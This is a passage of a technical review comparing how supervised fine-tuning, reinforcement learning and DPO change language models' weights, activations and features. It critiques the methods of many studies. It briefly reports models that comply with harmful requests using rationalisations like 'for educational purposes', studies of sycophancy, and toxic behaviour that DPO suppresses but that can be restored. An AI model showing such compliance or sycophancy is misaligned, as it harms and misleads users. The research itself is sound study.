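The language-model experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with many settings for each method and no KL penalty in the RL runs. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. RL again forgot less at the same accuracy on the new task, but the curve fitted less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. *RL's Razor* attributes the scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. That may be right, but forgetting may also have other causes. The closest correct distribution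 is also harder to calculate over whole written solutions than over ten digits.

### On-policy text or penalties for wrong answers

Unlike SFT, RL also lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate this from the effect of on-policy text, *RL's Razor* trained the model on the chemistry questions with four objectives. GRPO and the simpler 1–0 Reinforce both used the model's own answers, but 1–0 Reinforce trained only on the correct ones, while GRPO also penalised the wrong ones. SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, used outside answers, and SimPO also penalised wrong ones.

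1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the base model than the other two did. Penalties for wrong answers therefore don't explain RL's smaller shift, at least on this task. An explicit KL penalty doesn't explain it either, because the RL runs had none.

### How many weights change

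A model whose outputs stay close to those of the original model might still have different weights throughout. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared released models before and after each training stage. RL and preference training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights after more than 8,000 RL steps. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices rather than in a few layers.

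They then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that hadn't changed the first time. The resulting models performed at least as well as the originals on average, and all their weights matched the originals to within 0.0001. This looks like strong evidence that RL changes only a small subnetwork.

Much of this sparsity comes from the number format, however. Training software for RL commonly uses bfloat16, which stores numbers with few significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart. If an update would move a weight there by 0.00003, the stored value may not change. When *RL's Razor* repeated its training with the finer float32 format, the models performed the same and the sparsity disappeared.

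The counting rule also made the sparsity look larger. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. On a newer set of models, they found that RL still left more weights unchanged than SFT, at 36% to 92% compared with 0.6% to 18.8%. Raising the RL learning rate, however, removed most of the sparsity.

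So the sparsity shows that RL makes many very small changes rather than selecting a few weights to change. The frozen-weight experiment is also consistent with this, since freezing the other weights should make little difference if they would barely have moved.

The source of the text also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues report that SFT on correct answers sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in a model that had first gone through SFT on similar text, but less than 8% in models that had not. DPO's text is off-policy in both cases, which suggests that the number of changed weights depends on how probable the text already is for the model, not on whether the current model wrote it. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from GRPO had little effect, lowering the unchanged share from 69.8% to 68.8%.

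### Where in the matrices the changes lie

A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, its singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures the input along one direction, $v_i$, scales the result by $\sigma_i$, and writes it along another direction, $u_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the principal ones. If training rotates their directions, it changes the operations that dominate the layer.

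Zhu and colleagues argue that RL should leave them mostly alone. Each on-policy step changes the output distribution only slightly, even without a KL penalty. If the change in KL is at most $K$, the weight update $\Delta$ obeys

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \lesssim \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the least sensitivity of the outputs to weight changes in the directions the update uses. A small update can rotate well-separated principal directions only a little. The bound has two weaknesses. It covers a single step, and thousands of small steps can add up. It is also loose where $\mu$ is tiny, and those insensitive directions are where Zhu and colleagues expect the updates to go.

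Their measurements agree with the prediction. They compared the singular values before and after training, and used principal angles to compare the leading singular directions. In a Qwen3-8B model that went through SFT and then RL, the RL stage barely rotated the directions and left the singular values nearly identical, while SFT changed both substantially more. The same contrast appeared between two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with RL, which had similar mathematics scores. The singular values of a 1.5-billion-parameter model also changed little over more than 3,000 RL steps. Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO and SimPO showed little rotation as well, so small rotation is not unique to on-policy training.

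Zhu and colleagues also claim that RL avoids the individual weights that contribute most to the principal parts. Changes to these weights appeared less often than chance would predict. But these weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 has wider gaps between large numbers, so an update of the same size is less likely to show up in a large weight than in a small one. This effect alone would produce some of the pattern.

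More direct evidence comes from an experiment that restricted which weights RL could update. Training progressed most slowly when RL could update only the half of the weights most involved in the principal parts. When it could update only the less involved weights and the smallest weights, together about 70% of the total, it closely matched ordinary RL in accuracy and distance from the base model. At least in this 1.5-billion-parameter model, then, RL does not need to change most of the principal weights.

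The location of the visible changes also depends on the starting model. Across five RL runs with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights in one layer had Jaccard overlaps of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights inside two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in a way that left the model's outputs the same. After RL, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers RL. The evidence is weaker than that, because rotation changes which weight each position in the matrix holds, so the overlap could fall even if both runs made equivalent changes.

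### A nearly straight path through weight space

Instead of comparing only the first and last models, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, followed the path between them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems for 500 steps and saved every checkpoint. For each weight matrix, they found that one direction $v$ described most of the useful change:

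$$W_t \approx W_0 + c_t\, v$$

The coefficient $c_t$ grew almost linearly with the step number $t$ ($R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices). Rebuilding the models from this one direction per matrix preserved nearly all the accuracy gain.

This "rank-one" result seems to contradict Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that RL's weight changes have over 99% of the maximum possible rank. But the two ranks describe different things. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix changes by

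$$\Delta W_t = t\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every change is a multiple of the same matrix, so the path has rank one. Each change has rank two, the maximum, because it affects every input direction. RL can therefore follow a rank-one path while changing a matrix in every input direction.

The high $R^2$ is less remarkable than it seems, because cumulative changes look orderly even when the individual steps are random. If a long random walk in many dimensions is measured from its start in the same way, about 81% of its squared distance lies along one direction, and its coefficient along that direction fits a straight line with an $R^2$ of about 0.96.

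But a random walk would not improve the model, and this path predicted later gains. Wei and colleagues fitted the line to the first 15% or 20% of training and extended it to the end without further RL.

| Model | Base accuracy | Full RL | Extended line | Training used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 20% |

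These scores are on the MATH benchmark. Drawing a line between two checkpoints, without first isolating a dominant direction, also gave 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2%, so most of the result comes from how straight the path is rather than from the rank-one step. A late reorganisation would be hard to predict from the first 75 steps of training, so on these models and this data, RL seems to extend a change that begins early.

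### Raising or lowering a behaviour before RL

If RL mainly redistributes what the model already does, changing how often the model shows a behaviour before RL should change the result. Clay and colleagues tested this with the film-quotation task. They first used SFT to make the quotation more common in some copies of each model, and trained other copies to avoid it. They then applied the same all-or-nothing reward.

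| Model | Unmodified: before → after RL | Raised by SFT: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

All the copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at 0%. Qwen3-8B gives the clearest comparison, because it went from complete failure to complete success after SFT had supplied the behaviour. The result was similar on the competition mathematics problem. With the all-or-nothing reward, a model that SFT had raised to 26.6% reached 85.9%, compared with about 10% for the unmodified model.

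These experiments show that RL depends on how often the starting model produces a behaviour, but they provide less evidence about what that model represents. The partial recovery of the suppressed model on the mathematics problem suggests that a model can encode everything needed for an answer and still almost never write it.

A model's score after SFT can also be a poor guide to how well RL will work. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave copies of the same base models different versions of SFT, then identical RL on logic puzzles. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability had the best score before RL and the worst afterwards. The method they propose gives a token less weight in SFT if the model assigns low probability to the rest of the example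 after it. After RL, the model scored 38.3% with this weighting, compared with 13.1% with ordinary SFT. They also report that its weights changed less during RL.

Training on a model's own text limits how much one step can change the model, but many steps can still do severe damage if the reward carries no useful information. Clay and colleagues trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 on its own answers with random rewards. With 10,000 varied prompts, its output became much more random after about 400 steps, and its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed. With only 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction-following scores dropped by only two or three points.

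### Why weight change is a poor guide to representational change

A tiny change to each weight can produce a large change in an activation. Suppose a neuron has 2,000 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and training changes every weight by 0.0001. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the inputs, the neuron's weighted sum typically shifts by about 0.0045. If every change has the same sign as its input, the sum shifts by 0.2, over 40 times as much. Gradient training tends to align the changes in this way for the inputs it trains on, and later layers can amplify the result. A small weight update therefore doesn't rule out a new feature on a narrow set of texts.

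Large weight changes can also leave every representation in the residual stream as it was. In an attention layer, one matrix $W_V$ extracts information from a token and another, $W_O$, writes it to the stream. For any rotation $R$,

$$(W_O R^{-1})(R W_V) = W_O W_V$$

Both matrices can change almost completely while their product, and so the layer's output, stays the same. Zhu and colleagues applied rotations that work this way. A change to a matrix also doesn't affect the output for texts whose activations have no component in the directions the change acts on.

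*RL's Razor* compared the activations directly on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using models that SFT and RL had brought to similar accuracy on the new task. On the near-neighbour variant of CKA, the RL model's similarity to the base was 0.94 and the SFT model's was 0.56. This agrees with the weight studies and the function-calling experiment of Chen and colleagues, in which SFT moved the activations beyond the rerun band and GRPO did not. But the *RL's Razor* comparison has no rerun band, and its measure is sensitive to outliers. Wikipedia paragraphs are also unlike the training tasks, so the comparison could miss changes that appear only when the model works on a mathematics problem.

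## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same problems

A single similarity score, like the one in *RL's Razor*, doesn't show which features changed. Several groups have trained the same starting model with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on the same problems, then examined smaller parts of the resulting models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) went furthest, comparing individual features and then intervening on some of them.

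They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 math problems. For SFT, a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a chain of thought for each problem, and they kept the chains that reached the correct answer. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers and no KL penalty. In both cases, they trained every weight and went through the problems once.

| Starting model and test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
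|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH500 | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, CommonsenseQA | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, SciQ | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |

SFT and RL brought Qwen2.5-7B to similar scores in mathematics, but after SFT it failed most of the everyday questions in CommonsenseQA. SFT may have disturbed the way the model answers without making it forget what it knew. A different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, may have had a similar problem before training. It scored at about the level of guessing on the same five-option questions, and RL on mathematics then raised its score to 50.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it much common sense, so it probably had the knowledge already but failed to express it in the form the test required.

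### How a crosscoder compares models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text. The encoder turns their two activations into one list of feature strengths $z_k$, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds its activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\mathrm{base}} h^{\mathrm{base}} + W^{\mathrm{tuned}} h^{\mathrm{tuned}} + b\big), \qquad \hat h^{\,m} = \sum_k z_k\, d_k^{\,m} + b^{\,m}$$

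ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $m$ stands for either model. Each feature has one strength but two directions, $d_k^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $d_k^{\mathrm{tuned}}$. If only the tuned model uses a feature, its direction in the base model should have a length near zero. The normalized relative norm (NRN) measures this:

$$\mathrm{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\mathrm{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\mathrm{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

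The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If a feature's direction is (0.3, −0.1) in the base model and (0.9, 0.7) in the tuned one, the sums are 0.4 and 1.6, and the NRN is 1.6/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.8. An NRN of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, 1 means only the tuned model uses it, and 0 means only the base model does.

Two crosscoders trained separately learn different dictionaries, so their features do not correspond one to one. To compare SFT with RL directly, Shi and colleagues also trained a single crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together. For each feature, a model's attribution score is its sum divided by the total for all three models. If the RL model's direction in the example has a sum of 0.5, the scores are 0.16 for the base model, 0.64 for SFT and 0.20 for RL. A feature that all three models use equally would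 score one third for each.

The crosscoders read the middle layer of each model. Their training text was half general web text and half reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

### Many specialised features after SFT, few after RL

Most features had an NRN near 0.5 after either method, which means that the base and tuned models shared them. But after SFT, a substantial number had an NRN above 0.8, some close to 1, and a smaller group had an NRN near 0. Shi and colleagues interpret the high-NRN features as ones that SFT created and the low-NRN features as ones that it dropped. After RL, very few features were at either extreme. The three-model crosscoder showed the same difference between SFT and RL, as did a repetition on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

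Shi and colleagues also followed the features over time. For each method, they saved five checkpoints, trained a new crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model, and listed the 50 features with the highest NRN. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early in training, while consecutive RL lists shared almost no features until near the end. They conclude that SFT settles early on a fixed set of features, while RL keeps reordering the few that it changes.

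The conclusion about timing is much less certain than the one about numbers. Each list comes from a separately trained crosscoder, and the paper warns that features from such crosscoders are not directly comparable. RL's turnover could also be noise, because when almost every feature has an NRN near 0.5, tiny fluctuations determine which 50 rank highest.

### How a crosscoder can invent new features

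The usual crosscoder loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error so that few features are active at once:

$$L = \sum_m \lVert h^m - \hat h^{\,m}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k\big(\lVert d_k^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_k^{\mathrm{tuned}}\rVert\big)$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

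They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda = 1$. For a feature of true strength $s$, the loss is lowest when the length $\ell$ minimises $(s-\ell)^2 + \ell$, which gives $\ell = s - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. The tuned direction therefore gets a length of 0.5 and the base direction a length of 0. The NRN is 1, although the true strengths would give 1/1.4, or 0.71. As a result, the crosscoder makes a feature that training only strengthened look new.

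The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two, one with a direction only in the tuned model and one with a direction only in the base model. The penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so the loss doesn't discourage the split. Training then appears to have created one feature and dropped another, when both represent the same property. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

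To catch both errors, they take a supposedly new feature and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

$$c^{\,m} = \arg\min_c \sum_i \big\lVert c\, z_k(x_i)\, d_k^{\mathrm{tuned}} - h^m(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

The ratio $c^{\mathrm{base}}/c^{\mathrm{tuned}}$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the tuned model and near 1 if both models have it equally. Calculating the ratio separately on the reconstruction and on its error shows which artifact is responsible. Minder and colleagues applied this test to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that the ordinary crosscoder had labelled as chat-only failed the test.

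A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely removed the problem by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text, without penalizing vector lengths. Some features still appeared only in the chat model, including ones that respond to harmful requests or to false claims by the user. Minder and colleagues added features from this crosscoder to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. The half of the features that the crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions early in an answer, compared with 6% for the other half. Post-training therefore changed more here than the artifacts can explain, although this method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different situations.

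Shi and colleagues used this penalty in both their two-model and three-model crosscoders. They report neither the scaling test nor a BatchTopK version, so their results don't establish how many features SFT created or dropped. Some features at the two extremes may be halves of the same feature.

The contrast between SFT and RL is harder to dismiss, because the same loss produced far fewer extreme features for RL. SFT probably did change the activations more than RL did, but this analysis might not distinguish a feature that SFT made two or three times stronger from one that it created.

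### Switching features on and off

Shi and colleagues next looked for features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. On five question-answering tests, they collected the items that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. For each item, they encoded the two models' final-token activations separately and measured how much stronger each feature was in the RL model. They kept only the features whose average difference was more than 20% of the test's largest average difference on all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

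Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail between 14% and 46% of the selected items. Setting them to a high value (3.0) in the base models let those models answer between 12.5% and 55.6% correctly. On LogiQA and PIQA, two tests not used to choose the features, zeroing the features caused failures on 12% to 25% of items, and amplifying them fixed 23% to 33%. The paper concludes that a small set of features controls generalization and that the base model already has the knowledge it needs.

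The choice of items considerably weakens this conclusion. The base model starts at 0% on them and the RL model at 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the RL model's. If an intervention merely randomized the base model's answers, the model would still get about 25% right on a test with four options and 50% on a test with two. Amplification fixed 23.3% and 24.0% of the items on LogiQA, which has four options, and 28.2% and 32.9% on PIQA, which has two, so none of these results is better than guessing. The best result, 55.6% on SciQ with Qwen2.5-7B, is harder to explain this way because guessing would fix only about 25%.

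A control with random features would help settle the matter, but Shi and colleagues report none. Researchers could zero or amplify the same number of randomly chosen features of similar strength and see whether the scores change as much. They could also score the intervention on whole tests, including the questions the base model got right. If amplification introduced as many errors as it corrected, it would hardly count as generalization.

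The way the features were chosen raises another problem. During training, the encoder adds the contributions of both models before it calculates a feature's strength. Suppose that for some feature it weights the RL model's activation by 0.9 and the base model's by 0.1. If the two activations are identical, encoding them separately will still make the feature look stronger in the RL model. The same bias would appear on every test, which could account for some of the overlap of over 80% between the features selected on different tests.

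### Same problems, different text

Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between their models solely to the training method, but the training signal and learning rate also differed. Both methods used the same problems, but SFT trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions, while RL used only the correct final answers. Training on the teacher's off-policy text could by itself explain SFT's larger effect. The learning rate was also 50 times as high for SFT (0.00005 compared with 0.000001).

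A fairer comparison would use rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on correct answers sampled from the model itself. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares this method with GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO was 10.9 percentage points more accurate on the main test. On problems unlike the training data, it led by only 3.0 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 8.5, so the advantage there may be zero. These results measure accuracy, not changes to the features, but they suggest that much of SFT's poor generalization in other studies could come from the teacher's text.

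### Average shifts in activations and weights

The dataset and basic design came from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO and with SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B. One SFT version used traces with a long thinking phase, and another used traces without one. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, the base model averaged 45.7%. GRPO raised this to 53.2%, while SFT with thinking lowered it to 21.1%.

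To measure how the models changed internally, they reduced each layer's activations to two principal components, the directions of greatest variation. They then averaged the coordinates over texts and layers and calculated the distance between this average point and the base model's.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
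| SFT with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

Huan and colleagues use the smaller shift under RL to explain why RL preserves general abilities. Their results fit this explanation poorly on the non-reasoning tests, which matter most here. On those tests, RL and SFT with thinking moved the average point by almost the same distance (36.9 and 38.2), yet the RL model improved by 7.5 percentage points and the SFT model lost 24.6. A shift in the average also doesn't show whether individual features survived, since adding the same vector to every activation would move the average point without changing the differences between texts.

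Weight changes follow a similar pattern. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained one model (OLMo-2, according to their poster) separately with GRPO and SFT, using the same mathematics problems and similar settings. SFT improved mathematics performance more than GRPO did, but also reduced performance on other tasks more. Across 20 checkpoints per method, SFT shifted the output distribution sharply at the start of training, while GRPO shifted it gradually. Both methods most changed the query and key weights, which control what each token attends to, but SFT changed the weights far more overall and had a larger effect on the MLPs in the middle layers.

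Earlier research had linked those MLPs to factual memory, so Rajani and colleagues suspected that SFT lowered scores on knowledge tests by changing them. To test this, they froze parts of the model during training. Scores improved on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but fell on other tests, and they call the result inconclusive. In their subtitle, they claim that GRPO amplifies existing capabilities while SFT replaces them. The weight measurements alone can't support that claim, and the freezing experiment didn't settle it.

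### Attention heads and regions of activation space

Some studies look at attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. To find the heads that matter for an answer, they ran the model on a question and on an altered version of it, for example with the answer options swapped. They then searched for a small set of heads whose activations, when copied from the altered run into the original run, would change the answer to match the altered version. They call this set a circuit.

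The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of those in the model. The SFT circuit had about 265 and included 52% of the original ones. The RL circuit had about 296 and included 68%. Because these circuits are so large, a random set of 265 heads would contain about 46% of the original circuit, and a random set of 296 about 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap was therefore only slightly above chance, which could mean either that SFT severely disrupted the circuit or that the search is unreliable. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report how much the results of two searches on the same model differ.

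They also ran RL on the SFT model rather than directly on the starting model, so the 68% describes SFT followed by RL. If the search is reliable, RL restored heads that SFT had displaced, rather than leaving them unchanged. The RL model retained more of its earlier abilities despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that forgetting depends on how far a model's outputs move from the starting model's, although they measured the divergence on the old tasks and *RL's Razor* measured it on the new one.

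*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) likewise found many additional active heads after SFT on reasoning traces, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing about ten of them sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to near zero, so the SFT model depends on these heads, whether or not they do something new.

RL does not always change attention heads less than SFT does. *PolyFact* (2026) compares the two methods for teaching a model to recall the same facts across languages. Before this training, up to 50% of the heads most important for language processing in Qwen-2.5-7B were in the first layer. The peak share fell to around 40% after SFT and about 20% after GRPO, which spread these heads over the first eleven layers. The analysis is correlational, but it is a counterexample to any general rule that RL leaves the model's organisation unchanged.

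In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) describe the region of activation space that a concept occupies by its central direction, range of activation lengths and span. The span is the largest cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the central direction and any example of the concept. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 500 grade-school mathematics problems and tracked 18 concepts at five layers. Accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 53.6%, and most regions hardly changed. The clearest exception was "minute" as a unit of time, whose span at layer 27 shrank from 0.711 to 0.594, or from about 73° to 66°.

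That is weak evidence that RL sharpens selected concepts. The span depends only on the most distant example, so one unusual token could produce the whole change. With 90 combinations of concept and layer, a few are likely to stand out by chance, and there is no range from repeated runs to help estimate how many. Tang and colleagues did not train an SFT model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the sparse changes come from RL itself or from a short, mild training run.

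### Whether SFT only memorizes

Much of this research was done to explain the claim in the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which tested models on changed rules and new visual conditions in a card game and a navigation task. Only the models trained with RL handled the changes. But those models had already gone through SFT, because without it they did not produce answers in a stable format. The study therefore compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

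The difference can be much smaller on other tasks. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trained six sizes of Qwen3 to call software tools. SFT was best in 15 of 18 cases when training and test data came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 cases and SFT in 19. In those 54 cases, GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one percentage point.

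Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the slogan most directly in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and weak or negative results elsewhere. After eight passes, most of the other scores had risen above the base model's. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

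The recovery wasn't due only to more updates. With 640 updates in each case, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over the full set. Solution quality and model size also mattered. When Ren and colleagues replaced the generated solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, the coding score fell to 20.4%, well below the base model. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of the model gained little or got worse. They also ran GRPO on the same prompts with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings.

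The recovery did not extend to safety. Models trained on the long solutions complied with harmful requests more often, and 67.3% of their responses contained rationalisations such as "for educational purposes". The figure was 31.0% after SFT on the same problems and answers without the long reasoning, and 6.3% for the base model. A habit learned from long reasoning traces can thus generalize well beyond mathematics.

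The SFT models in the crosscoder study may represent an early stage of training, because Shi and colleagues trained them for a single pass, which is when Ren and colleagues found generalization at its weakest. Ren and colleagues measured only behaviour, so it remains unknown whether the specialised features would fade over further passes or remain while the other abilities returned.

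## What preference training with DPO changes

DPO changes a model least of all the methods by some measures, but most distinctively by others. In Chen and colleagues' reruns, DPO moved the activations barely further than a new random seed did. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues report in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* that DPO was the only one of six methods to reach a really different solution from SFT. Both findings can be true, because a small change can go in an unusual direction. But DPO had a much lower learning rate than SFT in both studies' main experiments, so it is hard to attribute the differences between them to the loss.

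### Toxicity that DPO bypassed

The idea that DPO leaves the old machinery in place goes back to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they trained GPT-2 medium on pairs of continuations, with the harmless one preferred over the toxic one. They then looked at the MLP layers, whose output is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j(h)\, w_j$$

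The activation $a_j$ depends on how well the incoming vector $h$ matches the neuron's input weights, and $w_j$ is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Some of these output vectors promote swear words. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged but shifted the activations slightly, so the neurons that write them fired less. For example, if a neuron fires only when its input is above zero, and the input used to be 0.5, a shift of −0.8 stops it from firing.

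Lee and colleagues undid the training by scaling up the input weights of a few toxic neurons, which made the model write toxic text again. DPO had therefore bypassed the mechanism for toxic text without removing it. The result is strong for GPT-2 medium, but that model is small and old, and toxicity may be unusually easy to trace to single neurons.

### Behavioural charts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied newer models and two other behaviours: repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy (going along with whatever the user believes).

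They first looked for neurons that go with each behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and a probe with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero picked out 26 of them for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then kept the few directions along which the values of these neurons vary most. They call this subspace a behavioural chart, and an activation's position $z$ in the chart should predict the behaviour:

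$$p \approx \sigma\big(\beta^\top (z + \tau)\big), \qquad z = U^\top h$$

Here $h$ contains the values of the selected neurons, $U$ contains the directions of the chart, $\beta$ is the gain and $\tau$ is the threshold. In the paper's terms, training *rewrites* the geometry if it changes $U$. It *reweights* the geometry if $U$ stays the same but the usual positions, the gain or the threshold change. Suppose a chart has one dimension, a gain of 1 and a threshold of −1. A position of 2 then gives a 73% chance of the behaviour. Moving the position to 0 lowers the chance to 27%, and so does keeping the position at 2 and changing the threshold to −3. Both changes are reweighting because the chart's direction stays the same.

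Wang and colleagues made two versions of each chart, one from the neurons' activations and one from how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output. Their formula for the second version keeps the sign of the contribution, but the code they ran drops it, so a neuron that cancels part of the output counts as much as one that adds to it.

To test whether the charts affect output, they amplified or suppressed the part of the activations that lies in the repetition chart. In all 23 models, the strongest amplification produced more repetition than the strongest suppression, by 12 percentage points on average. The difference was only 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, the model they went on to train. That model already repeated itself about 90% of the time on this test, so there was little room for an increase.

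### Charts after SFT and DPO

For each behaviour, Wang and colleagues trained some copies of Llama-3.1-8B to show more of it ("up") and others to show less ("down"). They used SFT on example answers, DPO on pairs of answers, or SFT followed by DPO. An appendix confirms that they used DPO for all the runs they describe as "reward optimization" in their conclusion and as RL in some labels. The controlled experiment includes no on-policy RL, so it can't be used to compare RL with SFT.

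| Behaviour and training | Overlap with the base chart (up / down) | Mean angle (up / down) | Behaviour score (up / down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, SFT | 0.693 / 0.711 | 27.8° / 25.8° | 0.723 / 0.372 |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.960 / 0.920 | 3.6° / 7.2° | 0.403 / 0.434 |
| Repetition, SFT then DPO | 0.598 / 0.604 | 36.1° / 35.2° | 0.942 / 0.565 |
| Sycophancy, SFT | 0.773 / 0.804 | 24.7° / 22.0° | 0.646 / 0.330 |
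| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.938 / 0.939 | 10.1° / 9.7° | 0.474 / 0.436 |
| Sycophancy, SFT then DPO | 0.721 / 0.695 | 29.0° / 30.9° | 0.666 / 0.297 |

For repetition, the behaviour score is the share of repeated three-character sequences; for sycophancy, it measures preference for the sycophantic answer. On average, the DPO models' charts had an overlap of 0.939 with the base model's chart and lay 7.6° from it, compared with 0.745 and 25.1° for SFT. In all four cases, applying DPO after SFT left the chart further from the base model's than SFT alone did.

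Wang and colleagues also fed the same four prompts, each with a truthful and a sycophantic answer, to the base model and to the models trained to be more sycophantic. The DPO model's activations stayed in the same region of the chart as the base model's. SFT, whether alone or followed by DPO, moved the activations to a different region. From all this, they conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour and that reward optimization mostly reweights it.

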